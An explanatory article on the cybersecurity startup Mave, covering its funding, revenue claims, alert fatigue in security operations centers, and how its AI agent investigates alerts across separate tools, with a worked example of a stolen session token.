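# Mave: a security startup with $34 million in funding and an AI platform that investigates cyber incidents

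## What is Mave, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Mave is an Israeli cybersecurity company that came out of stealth on 22 October 2026, when it announced $34 million in total funding. Raziel Oren and Guy Eshel, both veterans of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, founded it in 2025, as Orbach reported in *Cyber startup Mave raises $28 million Series A to automate threat investigations* (2026). Its product is an AI platform that investigates warnings of possible cyberattacks by querying the security tools a customer already owns, and that can also act against an attack within limits the customer sets. (Companies of the same name that sell real-estate software and a brain-stimulation headset have no connection with it.)

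Mave's intended buyers are organizations large enough to run a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches their systems for attacks and responds to them. Every SOC does roughly the same work, which *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) lists as collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real threats. An alert is an automatic notice from a security tool of a possible attack. Mave focuses mainly on the steps between the alert and the response.

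### One suspicious sign-in

An accountant's login at a large company might be used in Manchester at nine in the morning and in Singapore forty minutes later. The company's identity system, which checks passwords and decides who may open what, has a rule for this pattern, called "impossible travel", and raises an alert. The alert joins a queue in the SIEM (security information and event management), a central store that collects logs from many tools, searches them and raises alerts of its own. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security staff for the vendor Prophet Security, in which alerts waited an average of 55 minutes before an analyst picked them up, with a median of 23 minutes.

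A junior, or tier-1, analyst usually picks up the alert and does the triage, first deciding whether to close it or pass it on for more work. Tier 2 usually investigates what tier 1 passes on, and tier 3 handles forensics and hunts for threats, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026).

The evidence for that first decision is spread across several systems. The identity system holds the account's login history, known devices and privileges. Secure.com's *AI Provide Investigation Steps Security Alerts*, a vendor's guide, gives the example of a login from a new country, which is normal for a user who travels every week but suspicious for one who has worked from the same office for two years. The company's EDR (endpoint detection and response, software that monitors laptops and servers and can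 isolate them) shows whether anything odd is running on the accountant's laptop. Mail logs show whether someone has just set the mailbox to forward invoices to an outside address, and cloud logs show whether the Singapore session has started downloading files. Investigating means gathering this evidence to establish what happened, which systems were involved and whether the activity was hostile. A short investigation takes place during triage, and a longer one follows if the analyst escalates the alert to someone more senior.

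There is a sensible order for these checks. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, set it out as follows: whether the alert is relevant to this organization at all, what other alerts surround it, how the machine involved normally behaves, and only then the evidence of the attack itself. In earlier work the same group found that analysts who followed this order raised their odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%. (Those are odds, so an analyst who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 73% of the time.)

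Junior analysts do not work this way on their own. In the field study, five interns at a commercial SOC, each about three months into the job, thought aloud through 400 investigations. The 200 alerts they saw included 22 from attacks that the researchers had replayed into the SOC's sensors. The interns often relied on assumptions instead of examining all the relevant evidence, and they moved between screens in no consistent order. Five interns from similar degree programs are weak evidence about analysts in general, but *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a related problem among twelve employees of another working SOC, who judged real alarms correctly in 83% of cases but seldom gave a correct justification.

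If the accountant's company routes some of its traffic through a gateway in Singapore, nothing is wrong and the analyst closes the alert. Most analysts would call this a false positive, a harmless event that a tool flags as an attack. Yang, Chen and colleagues prefer the term "benign trigger" in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, because the detection rule matched what its author wrote it to match and the activity had a legitimate explanation. If the mailbox has a new forwarding rule, the analyst escalates the alert to a senior colleague, who works out how the intruder got in and what they took. The team then turns to containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by disabling the account or isolating the laptop.

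The serious mistake is to close the alert without opening the mail logs when the forwarding rule does exist. This is a false negative, a real attack that the team misses or dismisses as harmless. Because tier 1 controls what the senior tiers see, a wrong dismissal can delay detection considerably. A SOC also cannot judge itself on workload alone, since a system that dismissed every alert would create no work but miss every attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) pairs the share of alerts that reach an analyst with the false-negative rate, which is the number of dismissed attack alerts divided by all attack alerts.

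### Why alerts go unexamined

Attacks are so rare among recorded events that most alerts are false even when the detector is good. Suppose a tool checks a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events, the team receives about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) traces this result to the researcher Axelsson and treats the false alerts as a structural problem that teams would face even with well-written rules.

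The best field measurement comes from Yang and colleagues, who obtained about 115 million network alerts, covering four years, from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The SOC's nine staff faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About one alert in ten thousand was related to a successful attack. Benign triggers made up 49%, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. The center is unusual because parts of its network are open to researchers anywhere in the world, which makes hostile and legitimate connections hard to tell apart. The data also exclude alerts from laptops and servers. A bank would see different proportions, but the arithmetic above would still apply.

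A team can reduce the number of alerts by writing narrower detection rules, but it loses coverage. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behavior, which practitioners believe catch more, also create significantly more work for analysts. Narrowing a rule also has a more lasting effect than closing an alert, since it prevents every future alert of that kind. In Prophet Security's survey, 40% of respondents had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the people to investigate its alerts.

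Most figures on how many alerts go uninvestigated come from companies that sell products meant to fix the problem. Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst, has run its survey twice, and Channel Insider's *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI* covered the 2025 edition. Crogl, a competitor, paid the Ponemon Institute for a survey that CIO Dive summarized. Omdia, a research firm, surveyed security staff at companies with more than 750 employees for Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026). Techzine reported on a survey by Vectra AI, which sells threat detection.

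| Survey, as reported by | Sponsor | Respondents | Alerts a day | Share uninvestigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel Insider | Prophet Security (2025) | 282 | about 500 (smaller firms) to 3,000 (large firms) | about 40% |
| Kohgadai | Prophet Security (2026) | 250 | median about 100, mean near 1,000 | about 28% |
| CIO Dive | Crogl | 649 | 4,330 on average | 63% |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | 300 | no figure | 42% |
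| Techzine | Vectra AI | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% ("unaddressed") |

The spread is wide enough to suggest that respondents were counting different things. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) adds that seven people handle the 4,330 daily alerts in the Crogl survey. If they investigate 37% of them, each person gets through about 230 a day, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Prophet Security's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average, so "investigated" in the Crogl survey probably means little more than a glance. The fall from 40% to 28% between Prophet Security's two surveys does not show that matters improved, since different people may have answered. The surveys support only a looser claim, that a typical SOC leaves between a quarter and two thirds of its alerts uninvestigated. Even that claim relies on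 surveys whose sponsors have an interest in a high number.

Each alert takes longer to check because the evidence is scattered across tools. Analysts in the Omdia survey worked across 10.9 consoles on average, and only about 59% of their tools sent data to the SIEM, so the system meant to hold everything centrally lacked much of the evidence. Two thirds of the SOCs lost a fifth of their week to collecting and matching up data. Microsoft has a commercial interest in recommending consolidation because it sells a unified suite, but in the accountant's case it did take four separate systems to tell whether a login was hostile.

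Security teams have far fewer analysts than they need to investigate every alert. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, calculates that an organization with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to give each alert ten minutes. Ten minutes is the low end of what analysts needed for a single high-severity alert in a user study for *SherAgent* (2026), a research system for attack investigation, where the range was ten to twenty minutes. The baseline SOC in SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) has ten full-time staff and runs around the clock. Staffing one position for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people, so a team of that size can have about two analysts on duty at a time.

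This kind of load can cause alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues tie it to the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the false-positive rate, and the drop in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. Fatigue sets in when one or more of these exceeds what the site can tolerate. Analysts then suppress whole categories of alert, skim by severity label, and rely too heavily on the scores their tools assign.

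Skimming alerts by severity is more reasonable than vendors suggest. Secure.com cites an analysis of more than 25 million alerts by Intezer, another vendor, in which nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert labeled low-severity or informational, so about 99% began with one graded higher. The remaining 1% still matters, because Secure.com estimates that it amounts to about 50 real threats a year at a company with 450,000 alerts. In the breach of the retailer Target, the SOC missed alerts that security tools had raised before the attack. In Prophet Security's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning that it put customer data, systems or business at risk.

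### Fixed playbooks, and what Mave proposes instead

The security industry's earlier answer to this was SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), software that runs prewritten response scripts called playbooks. For the accountant's sign-in, a playbook might look up the Singapore address in a list of known hostile ones, message the accountant to ask whether the login was theirs, and lock the account if the answer is no. Fixed automation works well where the right response is always the same. Since 2020, the supercomputing center in Illinois has used a router that responds to some of its alerts without human involvement, for instance by blocking the addresses behind them.

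Playbooks run into difficulty when the next step depends on the last answer. Suppose the address appears on no list and the accountant does not reply. An analyst would search the mail logs, find the forwarding rule, check when someone created it and look for the same rule in other mailboxes. A playbook does this only if its author foresaw that branch, and each new tool or attack method requires more branches and someone to maintain them. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) also says that SOAR leaves the team to design every playbook and still does not carry out the investigation. Secure.com objects that static playbooks run identical steps whatever the context. Both claims warrant some caution, because Secure.com sells the alternative and the Hacker News article draws on vendor data. They are consistent with academic evidence from Yang and colleagues, who found that investigation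 after a successful attack was mostly manual and took 53 days on average, though many of the attacks in their records predate the automatic router.

Mave proposes to have an AI agent handle the branching. An agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools step by step to finish a task. According to Startupim's *MAVE Security*, a directory profile that the company has claimed, customers connect their tools through APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program query or command another) and their logs stay where they are. The profile describes this as a replacement for "fragmented SIEM and SOAR workflows". In the accountant's case, the platform would query the identity system, the EDR, the mail and the cloud logs, using each result to choose the next query, and give the analyst a verdict with the evidence for it. It could also lock the account if the customer's rules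 allowed that.

In a statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Cyber startup Mave steps out of the shadows with $34 million fundraising*, the company says its system "can investigate 100% of alerts within minutes". If it can do so accurately, security teams would no longer have to leave alerts without a proper look because they lack analyst hours. It would help less with attacks that set off no alert. In Illinois, network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that the researchers checked against them. According to Mave's profile, its agents also hunt continuously for unknown threats, and finding such attacks would depend more on that hunting than on faster triage.

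## What did the funding announcement say, and what do its figures show?

Mave's $34 million came from two rounds. Orbach lists a $6 million seed round led by Dell Technologies Capital and Emerge Ventures, and a $28 million Series A led by Red Dot Capital Partners with participation from Lumir Growth Partners. The Jerusalem Post at one point describes the total as a single round, which makes the latest investment look about a fifth larger than it was.

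A seed round is usually a startup's first substantial money from professional investors, and it pays for building a product and testing demand for it. A Series A usually follows once the product works and has some customers, and pays for selling it more widely. In both rounds, investors receive shares for cash, and the lead investor negotiates the terms and generally invests the most. Red Dot and Emerge are Israeli venture capital funds, Lumir is an Israeli-Australian one, and Dell Technologies Capital is the investment arm of the computer maker Dell. A corporate investor can introduce a startup to its parent's customers, but neither Orbach nor The Jerusalem Post reports that Dell uses or resells Mave's platform.

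Mave does not appear to have disclosed its valuation, the price investors put on the whole company. If the Series A investors bought 20% of the company for their $28 million, Mave was worth $140 million after the deal, and if they bought 15%, it was worth about $187 million. Both percentages are assumptions, in the usual range for a round of this kind.

A startup in "stealth" operates without publicity, often to avoid alerting competitors before it has much to sell. Mave was only partly secret, since Startupim's *MAVE Security · raw details*, a directory entry last updated on 17 May 2026, described the platform five months before the launch. The October announcement added the funding, the investors' names and business claims.

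Investors normally read a company's contracts and accounts before a Series A, and often call its customers, so Red Dot has probably seen figures that outsiders have not. Venture funds also expect many of their companies to fail, and they earn their returns from a few large successes. So Red Dot's decision to invest is reasonable evidence that Mave could become a large business, but much weaker evidence that its product works as described.

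According to Orbach, Mave plans to spend the money on AI research, its products for large organizations and international expansion, goals that almost any startup could list. The Jerusalem Post reports that Mave also intends to double its workforce, the only one of these plans that outsiders could later check.

### The founders, the company's age and its staff

Raziel Oren, the chief executive, previously led marketing and sales strategy at Wing Security, an Israeli company whose founders had run the Israeli military's cyber division and its cyber operations department. Guy Eshel, the chief technology officer, came from Alterya, another Israeli startup. Chainalysis, an American company that analyzes blockchain transactions, bought Alterya for about $150 million in January 2025, while Alterya was still in stealth.

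Accounts of Eshel's role there differ. Orbach calls Eshel the first employee, and later vice president of research and development. The Jerusalem Post calls Eshel "a founder and the first employee", but one person is rarely both, since founders hire the first employee. Orbach's version is more specific and probably right. The difference matters somewhat to investors, who prize founders who have already sold a company. By Orbach's account, Eshel helped build a company that was sold, but did not found it.

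The sources also seem to disagree about how quickly Mave raised the money. The Jerusalem Post puts the fundraising within roughly a year of the company's founding. Startupim, drawing on the Israeli companies registrar, dates the incorporation to 26 January 2025, almost 21 months before the launch. Both can be correct, because startups often announce a round months after it closes. Mave added a director on 17 March 2026, and a fund that leads a Series A commonly takes a board seat. If the new director came with the Series A, the investors committed their money about 14 months after incorporation, which might well appear as a year in a press release. This is a guess from one registry entry, and Mave may have added the director for another reason. The founders may also count from a later date than the registration, such as the day they began full-time work.

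The registry history also includes a charge dated 8 February 2026, which gives a creditor a claim on Mave's assets if the company fails to pay. The charge may secure a bank loan or a guarantee for office rent, but the directory doesn't list the creditor or the amount. Mave may therefore have some debt in addition to the equity it has sold.

Startupim marks Mave's profile as under review and warns that some of the data may be wrong. The page still labels the company "Pre-Funding" beside a total of $34.0 million raised, and it lists its last update as June but includes a headcount from September. The incorporation date is more trustworthy than the rest because it comes from a government register.

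The directory's September headcount is 14, while The Jerusalem Post reports over 30 employees in late October, most of them in Israel. Hiring is unlikely to explain the gap, since Mave would have had to more than double its staff in under two months. More likely, the directory missed some employees, because people who work for a company in stealth often leave it off their public profiles. The newspaper's figure is probably more accurate.

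Doubling its staff would take Mave past 60 people. At an assumed $200,000 per person, a staff of 30 costs $6 million a year and a staff of 60 costs $12 million. Without revenue, $34 million would support the larger team for less than three years, and the money already spent and the cost of running AI models would shorten that further. How long Mave can go before raising money again therefore depends a good deal on its revenue.

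### Growth of "about 400%"

The Jerusalem Post reports that Mave says its annual recurring revenue (ARR) run rate grew by about 400% over the past six months. An ARR run rate is current subscription revenue projected over a full year, usually the latest month's multiplied by twelve. A company that earns $25,000 from subscriptions in April has a run rate of $300,000, even if April was its first month of sales. It would take in that much over a year if every customer stayed and nothing else changed.

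Accounting standards do not define ARR, so each company sets its own definition. Some count a contract from the day the customer signs, and others from the day the service starts. A company can also include paid trials or fees that vary with use. Mave does not appear to have published its definition.

Read literally, growth of 400% means that Mave's run rate rose to five times its starting level, though people sometimes write "400%" when they mean that a figure quadrupled, which is growth of 300%. A fivefold rise in six months is about 31% a month, compounded. Few large businesses could grow that fast, but a very small one can do it with a single sale, and Mave gives no starting figure. The table shows the calculation for four possible starting points.

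| Run rate at the start | Run rate six months later | Amount added | Equivalent in contracts worth $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | less than half of one |
| $300,000 | $1.5 million | $1.2 million | about one |
| $1 million | $5 million | $4 million | four |
| $3 million | $15 million | $12 million | twelve |

A run rate that grew from $300,000 to $1.5 million and one that grew from $3 million to $15 million would show the same percentage increase. The smaller company may have won one large customer, and if that customer left when the contract ended, its run rate would fall most of the way back. The larger company would have persuaded something like a dozen large buyers, or many more small ones, which would be strong evidence of demand.

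Mave's age suggests a low starting point, since the company was only about 15 months old half a year before the launch. An undated Startupim page lists its product as still in research and development, but the directory gets the funding stage wrong, so that label is doubtful too. Large percentages are also common in such announcements. FinTech Global's *Why Mate Security's context play just raised $35m* (2026) reports that Mate Security, a competitor with a similar name, claimed growth of over 500% since the third quarter of 2025.

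### Deals of $1 million and above

The same article in The Jerusalem Post says that Mave is signing deals worth at least $1 million with Fortune 50 companies, global security service providers and financial institutions. The Fortune 50 are the fifty largest American companies by revenue. Some of them are banks, so one customer could belong to two of these groups. Security service providers monitor other companies' systems for a fee, so a contract with one might cover dozens of its clients, and the contract's final value might depend on how many of them adopt the platform.

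The article does not specify whether Mave's $1 million figure is total or annual contract value, and the difference matters. Total contract value is everything a customer agrees to pay over the life of a contract, including one-off charges such as setup. Annual contract value is the recurring part for a single year. A three-year contract with a total value of $1 million and no setup fee brings in about $333,000 a year, and only that smaller amount belongs in ARR. The total may also include later years that the customer has a right to cancel.

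Together, the claims about deals and growth allow a rough estimate of Mave's revenue. If Mave has no other revenue, about the smallest number of contracts that fits the plurals in the article is four: two with Fortune 50 banks, which would also count as financial institutions, and two with service providers. If each contract is worth $1 million a year, the run rate is now $4 million and, given the claimed growth, was about $800,000 half a year ago. If each is worth $1 million over three years, the run rate is about $1.3 million and was less than $270,000. Bigger deals or additional smaller customers would raise these figures, while the figures would be lower if some contracts were still under negotiation, which the phrase "already signing" allows. On this reading, Mave's revenue is probably in the low millions of dollars a year, but the estimate depends on the wording of one newspaper sentence.

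Contract value also doesn't measure how much of a customer's security work the platform does. Large organizations usually begin with a pilot, a limited trial in which the product might connect to a few tools and look at one type of alert while human analysts still handle everything. In a full deployment, it would connect to most of the customer's tools, handle alerts as they arrive and perhaps take action. A company can report a paid pilot as annual run rate, counting $50,000 for three months as $200,000 a year, although the customer has committed to only three months. A $1 million pilot would be unusual, so Mave's larger deals probably go beyond a trial, but customers often phase in a large contract over a year or more.

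The report names no customer. Security companies have ordinary reasons to withhold names, since attackers can plan around a customer's security products if they know which ones it uses, and many large buyers forbid their suppliers to name them. But the omission leaves journalists and prospective buyers with nobody outside Mave to ask. Mave could have given the number of paying customers, or the share of revenue from its largest one, without identifying anybody. No report since 25 October appears to have added a customer's name, a revenue figure or a valuation.

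### What companies spend on security

The Jerusalem Post cites a survey by "the American website Security Budget" to show the size of the market. The newspaper reports that organizations spend an average of about 0.69% of their revenue on cybersecurity, that this "translates to" about $2,300 per employee, and that it makes up 9% to 14% of IT spending at medium-sized and large organizations. These figures seem to come from at least two surveys, conducted seven years apart.

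The 0.69% matches the figure in the *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) by IANS, a security research firm, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm. They collected data from 587 chief information security officers (CISOs) between April and August 2025. Average security spending was 0.69% of revenue in both 2024 and 2025, and 10.9% of IT spending in 2025. The full version is titled "Security Budget Benchmark Report", which may explain the mention of a website called Security Budget.

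The $2,300 is much older. It matches Deloitte's *Just how much are financial institutions spending on cybersecurity* (2019), which announced a survey that the consulting firm ran in the fall of 2018 with an information-sharing body for the financial industry. Every respondent worked at a financial company, and spending ranged from $1,300 to $3,000 per employee. The full results, in Deloitte's *Pursuing cybersecurity maturity*, put average spending at 0.3% of revenue, less than half the share that the newspaper pairs with the same $2,300. The figure was soon out of date even for financial companies, since Journal of Cyber Policy's *Deloitte and FS-ISAC survey reveals why firms may need to prioritize* gives about $2,700 for the following year. The range of 9% to 14% of IT spending matches neither survey exactly, though Deloitte's ran from 6% to 14%.

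An average across all industries is a rough guide. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk*, a survey of more than 200 CISOs in retail and hospitality, found that security budgets in those industries had risen from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue. Company size makes an even larger difference. In *Cybersecurity Budget 2027*, a post for the security vendor Elisity, Treadwell (2026) reports, citing the 2026 edition of the IANS and Artico Search study, that companies with revenue under $100 million spent 21.6% of their IT budgets on security, compared with 7.7% at companies above $10 billion.

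The ratios give a rough sense of what a $1 million deal might mean. A company with $100 billion in revenue, about the scale of the Fortune 50, would spend $690 million a year on security at 0.69% of revenue. Very large companies tend to spend a smaller share than the average, so $350 million may be more realistic. In the 2025 survey, software accounted for 29% of the average security budget, and the largest companies spent 19% of their software money on security operations, the work that Mave automates. That implies about $19 million to $38 million a year for security operations software. A contract with Mave at $1 million a year would be 3% to 5% of that, which could easily be one division's budget or the budget for an extended experiment.

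For a bank with $5 billion in revenue, the same method gives about $1.6 million a year for all security operations software, using the 16% that companies of its size give to security operations. A $1 million annual contract would take up well over half of that, so the bank would be unlikely to sign it unless it planned to replace existing tools. A deal of a given size is therefore better evidence of Mave's role in a customer's defenses when the customer is smaller, and a $1 million contract may be the smallest commitment for the Fortune 50 customers whose names sound most impressive.

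The 2026 survey is better evidence of demand for a product like Mave's than spending totals are. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*, reports that 69% of more than 500 security executives named AI for security as their main priority for new money, and that 91% expected AI to make their teams more productive within a year. Treadwell reports that 51% listed automating security operations among their priorities for new funding. Staff shortages also point to demand, since only 11% of the CISOs in the 2025 survey considered their teams adequately staffed.

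But many of these buyers have no new money to spend. Treadwell reports that median growth in security budgets was zero for the second year in a row, and only 45% of budgets grew. AI accounted for just 3% of the average security budget. A CISO with a flat budget who wants Mave's platform has to cut another product, leave a position unfilled or spend less on outside services. Budgets show signs of such a shift. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, software's share of the average security budget rose from 29% to 35%, while the share for staff fell from 39% to about 37%.

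## How does the platform investigate an alert across separate tools?

According to The Jerusalem Post, when an alert arrives, Mave's platform queries each connected tool in the way that tool requires and combines the findings into one account of what happened. It keeps collecting new information during the investigation and does not build its own database of the customer's security data.

CybersecTools' June 2026 product directory entry, *Mave SecOps Operating System Platform*, divides the platform into three parts. Mave Brain investigates by gathering evidence from the connected systems, then produces a timeline, a finding that a reviewer can check, and an estimate of which accounts, machines and data the attack reached (the "blast radius"). Mave Warden hunts for threats that have set off no alert and prioritizes its searches using intelligence about current attack campaigns. Mave Controller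 carries out containment, such as disabling an account or quarantining a file, and records each step.

Analysts can also ask questions in plain language and get answers with the evidence attached. When a false positive keeps recurring, the platform drafts a change to the detection rule, checks its likely effect and submits it for approval. The approval step guards against a rule so narrow that it also suppresses alerts about real attacks.

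Startupim adds that the platform tests a customer's coverage for blind spots and sends its results back to the customer's SIEM and case management system. Startupim also mentions replacing SIEM workflows, but Mave presumably expects many customers to keep their SIEM, since the platform sends results to it.

Mave does not appear to have published which language models it uses, who hosts them, how many queries it makes per alert, how it recognizes the same person in different tools, or what makes it stop an investigation. An outsider would need these details to judge the design. Although Mave promises no additional database, a language model has to read query results to interpret them, and Mave's record of every query and decision has to be stored somewhere. If that record includes the evidence, it contains customer data. Published research systems show how such a product can work, though Mave's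 may differ in any detail.

### From an alert to a verdict

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built one of the simpler working versions at the University of Oslo and Norway's defense research establishment. Their system starts with an alert that reads only "Suspicious behaviour" and half an hour of logs from the web server involved. A fixed overview query counts the events and lists the most frequent alert types and network addresses. A language model then uses the alert and overview to plan what to collect. It can choose up to four ready-made database queries and write one of its own, and must also search the plain-text logs for keywords it selects.

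A second call to the model summarizes the results. A third takes that summary and returns one of four answers: malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. The last answer restarts the loop, though the researchers allowed only two passes. Because the third call receives only the summary, facts the summary omits cannot affect the verdict.

A commercial platform follows a similar loop, with evidence spread over a dozen products. It first reads the alert for the user, device, network addresses and time involved. It then needs at least two hypotheses, one innocent and one hostile, that would leave different traces. A good next query would distinguish between them with little work. For the accountant's sign-in from Singapore, checking whether the company owns the address is quick and might settle the matter, while a full history of every program on the laptop is slow to retrieve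 and may not help.

The agent must then put its question into a form that the tool accepts. Microsoft's logs use a query language called Kusto, Splunk has its own, and some products offer only an API with a few filters. Designers can limit the agent's mistakes by giving it a small set of ready-made search functions. The agents in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* had four: fetching alerts by rule, machine and time, following a user or address through the security records, counting alerts by any field, and looking for spikes or rare combinations. Free-form queries can answer questions that no designer foresaw, but they fail more often. Elastic, which sells search and security software and runs AI agents in its own SOC, describes agents' queries failing because a name had the wrong capitalization or a field did not exist in the log.

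Matching the same person or machine across systems is hard because each tool may identify them differently. Even Microsoft's own products use different names for the same user number. According to its guide to tracing identity activity, the number appears as "User ID" in the sign-in log, "UserObjectId" in the log for SharePoint (its file-sharing service), "TokenObjectId" in the log for Exchange (its mail service) and "UserKey" in the log for Teams. An EDR product from another vendor may record only a laptop's serial number and a local username, so the agent needs an inventory that links the laptop to its owner. Query, which sells software for searching data in place, recommends translating every tool's records into a common format before an AI agent sees them. Shared computers and reassigned network addresses make it easy to attribute one employee's activity to another.

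Timestamps also need careful matching, because one tool may record universal time and another local time, some clocks run fast, and some logs record when an entry arrived instead of when the event happened. An agent that gets the order of events wrong may mistake a consequence for a cause.

After each result, the agent revises its hypotheses and decides whether to continue. An empty search result is the easiest to misread, because it may mean that nothing happened, that the query was wrong, or that nobody kept the log. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, an agent that chose each query based on the last result dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. The paper's own design, AIDA, closes an alert only if it has positive evidence of an innocent explanation or has searched thoroughly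 enough to justify closing it. It records evidence, proposed verdicts and objections in a ledger that can be added to but not overwritten, so a reviewer can see what the system had found each time it changed its verdict. Mave also promises a complete record, but has not said whether anyone can alter it afterward.

### A stolen session, query by query

When someone signs in to a web service, the service gives their browser a token so they do not have to enter a password for every page. Anyone who copies the token can use the account until the token expires or an administrator cancels it. Microsoft explains in its guidance on token theft that multifactor authentication does not stop this, because the real user has already passed that check.

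In this invented case, a designer at a British company signs in at 09:02 UTC on a July morning. At 09:35 an alert arrives from a rule like Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Session Reuse with Suspicious Graph Access*. That rule runs every five minutes and flags a user who signs in and then reaches Microsoft Graph from a different network address in the same session. Programs use Microsoft Graph to read a company's Microsoft data. The designer may have switched on a VPN, which routes traffic through another address, or a thief may be using a copied token.

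| Query | Result | Effect on the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity system: all events in this session | Sign-in from the office at 09:02; token renewed at 09:29 from a hosting company's address | Both remain possible, since VPNs often use hosting companies |
| 2. Network inventory: is the address the company's? | No | Excludes the company's VPN, but not a private one |
| 3. EDR: programs and connections on the laptop | Laptop stayed on the office network with no VPN; at 09:17 a new "PDF converter" read the browser's stored tokens and contacted an unknown server | Theft explains the evidence; a change of network no longer does |
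| 4. SharePoint: file activity in this session | 212 downloads from the hosting address between 09:30 and 09:34; three from the office | The thief has taken files |
| 5. Exchange: mail activity in this session | Nothing | Mail may be untouched, or the search may have missed something |
| 6. Exchange: all activity on this account since 09:29 | One combined entry for 40 messages read from the hosting address | The thief has also read mail |
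| 7. Identity system: other accounts used from that address | None | No sign of a second stolen account |
| 8. EDR: other computers with the converter | One laptop, where it never ran | One more machine needs cleaning |

The platform classifies the activity as malicious and gives a timeline that starts at 09:17. The analyst can rerun any of the eight queries to check the verdict. A fixed playbook would probably lack a step like query 8, because that query depends on a program that was unknown until query 3 found it.

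If the EDR reports times in British summer time, the converter appears to run at 10:17, 48 minutes after the thief's first activity, and an agent that ignored the time zone difference would discard the true cause. The designer and the thief also share a session number, so only the network address separates their downloads in query 4. If the thief had routed traffic through the designer's laptop, the addresses would have matched, and the alert might never have fired.

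Query 5 returns no results because the Exchange log omits the session number from some combined entries and from entries created by background processes. Microsoft documents this gap. An agent that accepted the empty result without checking further would have told the company that its mail was safe.

This case is easier than many because Microsoft attaches the original sign-in's ID to every token that follows from it. Before that, Microsoft says, investigators relied on complex joins between tables, often with limited accuracy. Investigations across different vendors' products still depend on weaker links such as names, addresses and times.

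### Querying in place or copying to one store

Mave uses federated investigation, querying evidence where it is already stored, while a SIEM collects logs before anyone needs them. SIEM vendors commonly charge by data volume, so customers pay for logs that nobody reads. In *Is log centralization dead?*, a practitioner's post, Equilibrium Security says companies commonly use little of the data they collect, and notes that a company using half of it still pays for the other half. Cloud providers also charge to move data out of their systems. Even Hathi, writing for the SIEM vendor Splunk in *Beyond the Data Lake*, calls copying everything into one central store costly and impractical.

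Federated investigation avoids much of that cost but adds the cost of processing data with a language model. Query estimates that this is about ten times as expensive as searching the data. To save money, an agent has to retrieve only a few relevant records from each tool.

A live query also shows a system's current state, such as whether the stolen session is still active, while logs take anywhere from seconds to many minutes to reach a central store. But an intruder may already have altered the current state. If the intruder deletes a mail-forwarding rule after using it, the settings look normal, and only a log of past changes shows that the rule existed. If the intruder can also erase the mail system's log, a copy kept elsewhere may be the only evidence left.

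How long an investigation takes depends on the slowest tools. Many of the queries in the designer's case needed earlier results, so the agent could not send them all at once. Twenty queries in a row take less than two minutes if each tool responds in five seconds, and ten minutes if each takes thirty seconds. Either would fit Mave's claim that it investigates alerts "within minutes".

The load on the tools could be a more serious limit. An organization with 1,000 alerts a day and 20 queries for each would make 20,000 API calls a day, or about 14 a minute if the alerts arrived evenly. But alerts arrive unevenly, and if an attack or a faulty rule set off 200 in ten minutes, the platform would need 400 calls a minute to keep up. Software vendors usually cap the number of calls a customer can make, and other programs may share that cap. An agent that reached it would have to wait, quite possibly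 during an attack. Many APIs also split long results into pages, which adds calls. At 100 entries a page, the 212 downloads in the designer's case would take three calls. Treating related alerts as one investigation and reusing recent answers would reduce the load, but Mave has not said whether it does either.

Log retention is a reason to have a central store, because each product deletes its logs on its own schedule. CloudTrail, which records activity in Amazon's cloud, keeps 90 days of searchable history by default, and other products keep less. Investigations at the Illinois supercomputing center averaged 53 days, so a tool that kept logs for 30 days could delete the earliest evidence before an investigation of that length ended. Customers can pay for longer retention in each tool, but this reduces what they save by not having a central store.

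Neither approach can recover a log that nobody kept. Chuvakin makes this point in *Decoupled SIEM* against the idea that AI agents will fix federated search. But federated investigation can reach logs that were kept but never got to the SIEM, a common gap in the Omdia survey. A live query may be the only way to see those logs without opening another console.

Slow attacks are the hardest case for federation. An attacker might try one password on each account every few days for three months, from changing addresses, and never do enough in one day to trigger a rule in any single tool. A central store can count such events continuously across all its sources. A federated platform has to query every tool repeatedly, which uses up API calls, and it can look back only as far as each tool's logs go. Hathi contrasts continuous correlation in a purpose-built index with the "remote query lag" of federated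 search, and proposes copying the most critical data into a fast store on demand. Vega, which sells federated analysis, concedes that a central system works best for small volumes of data that need many joins between tables. Mave assigns continuous hunting to Warden, but has not explained how Warden handles short retention or API limits.

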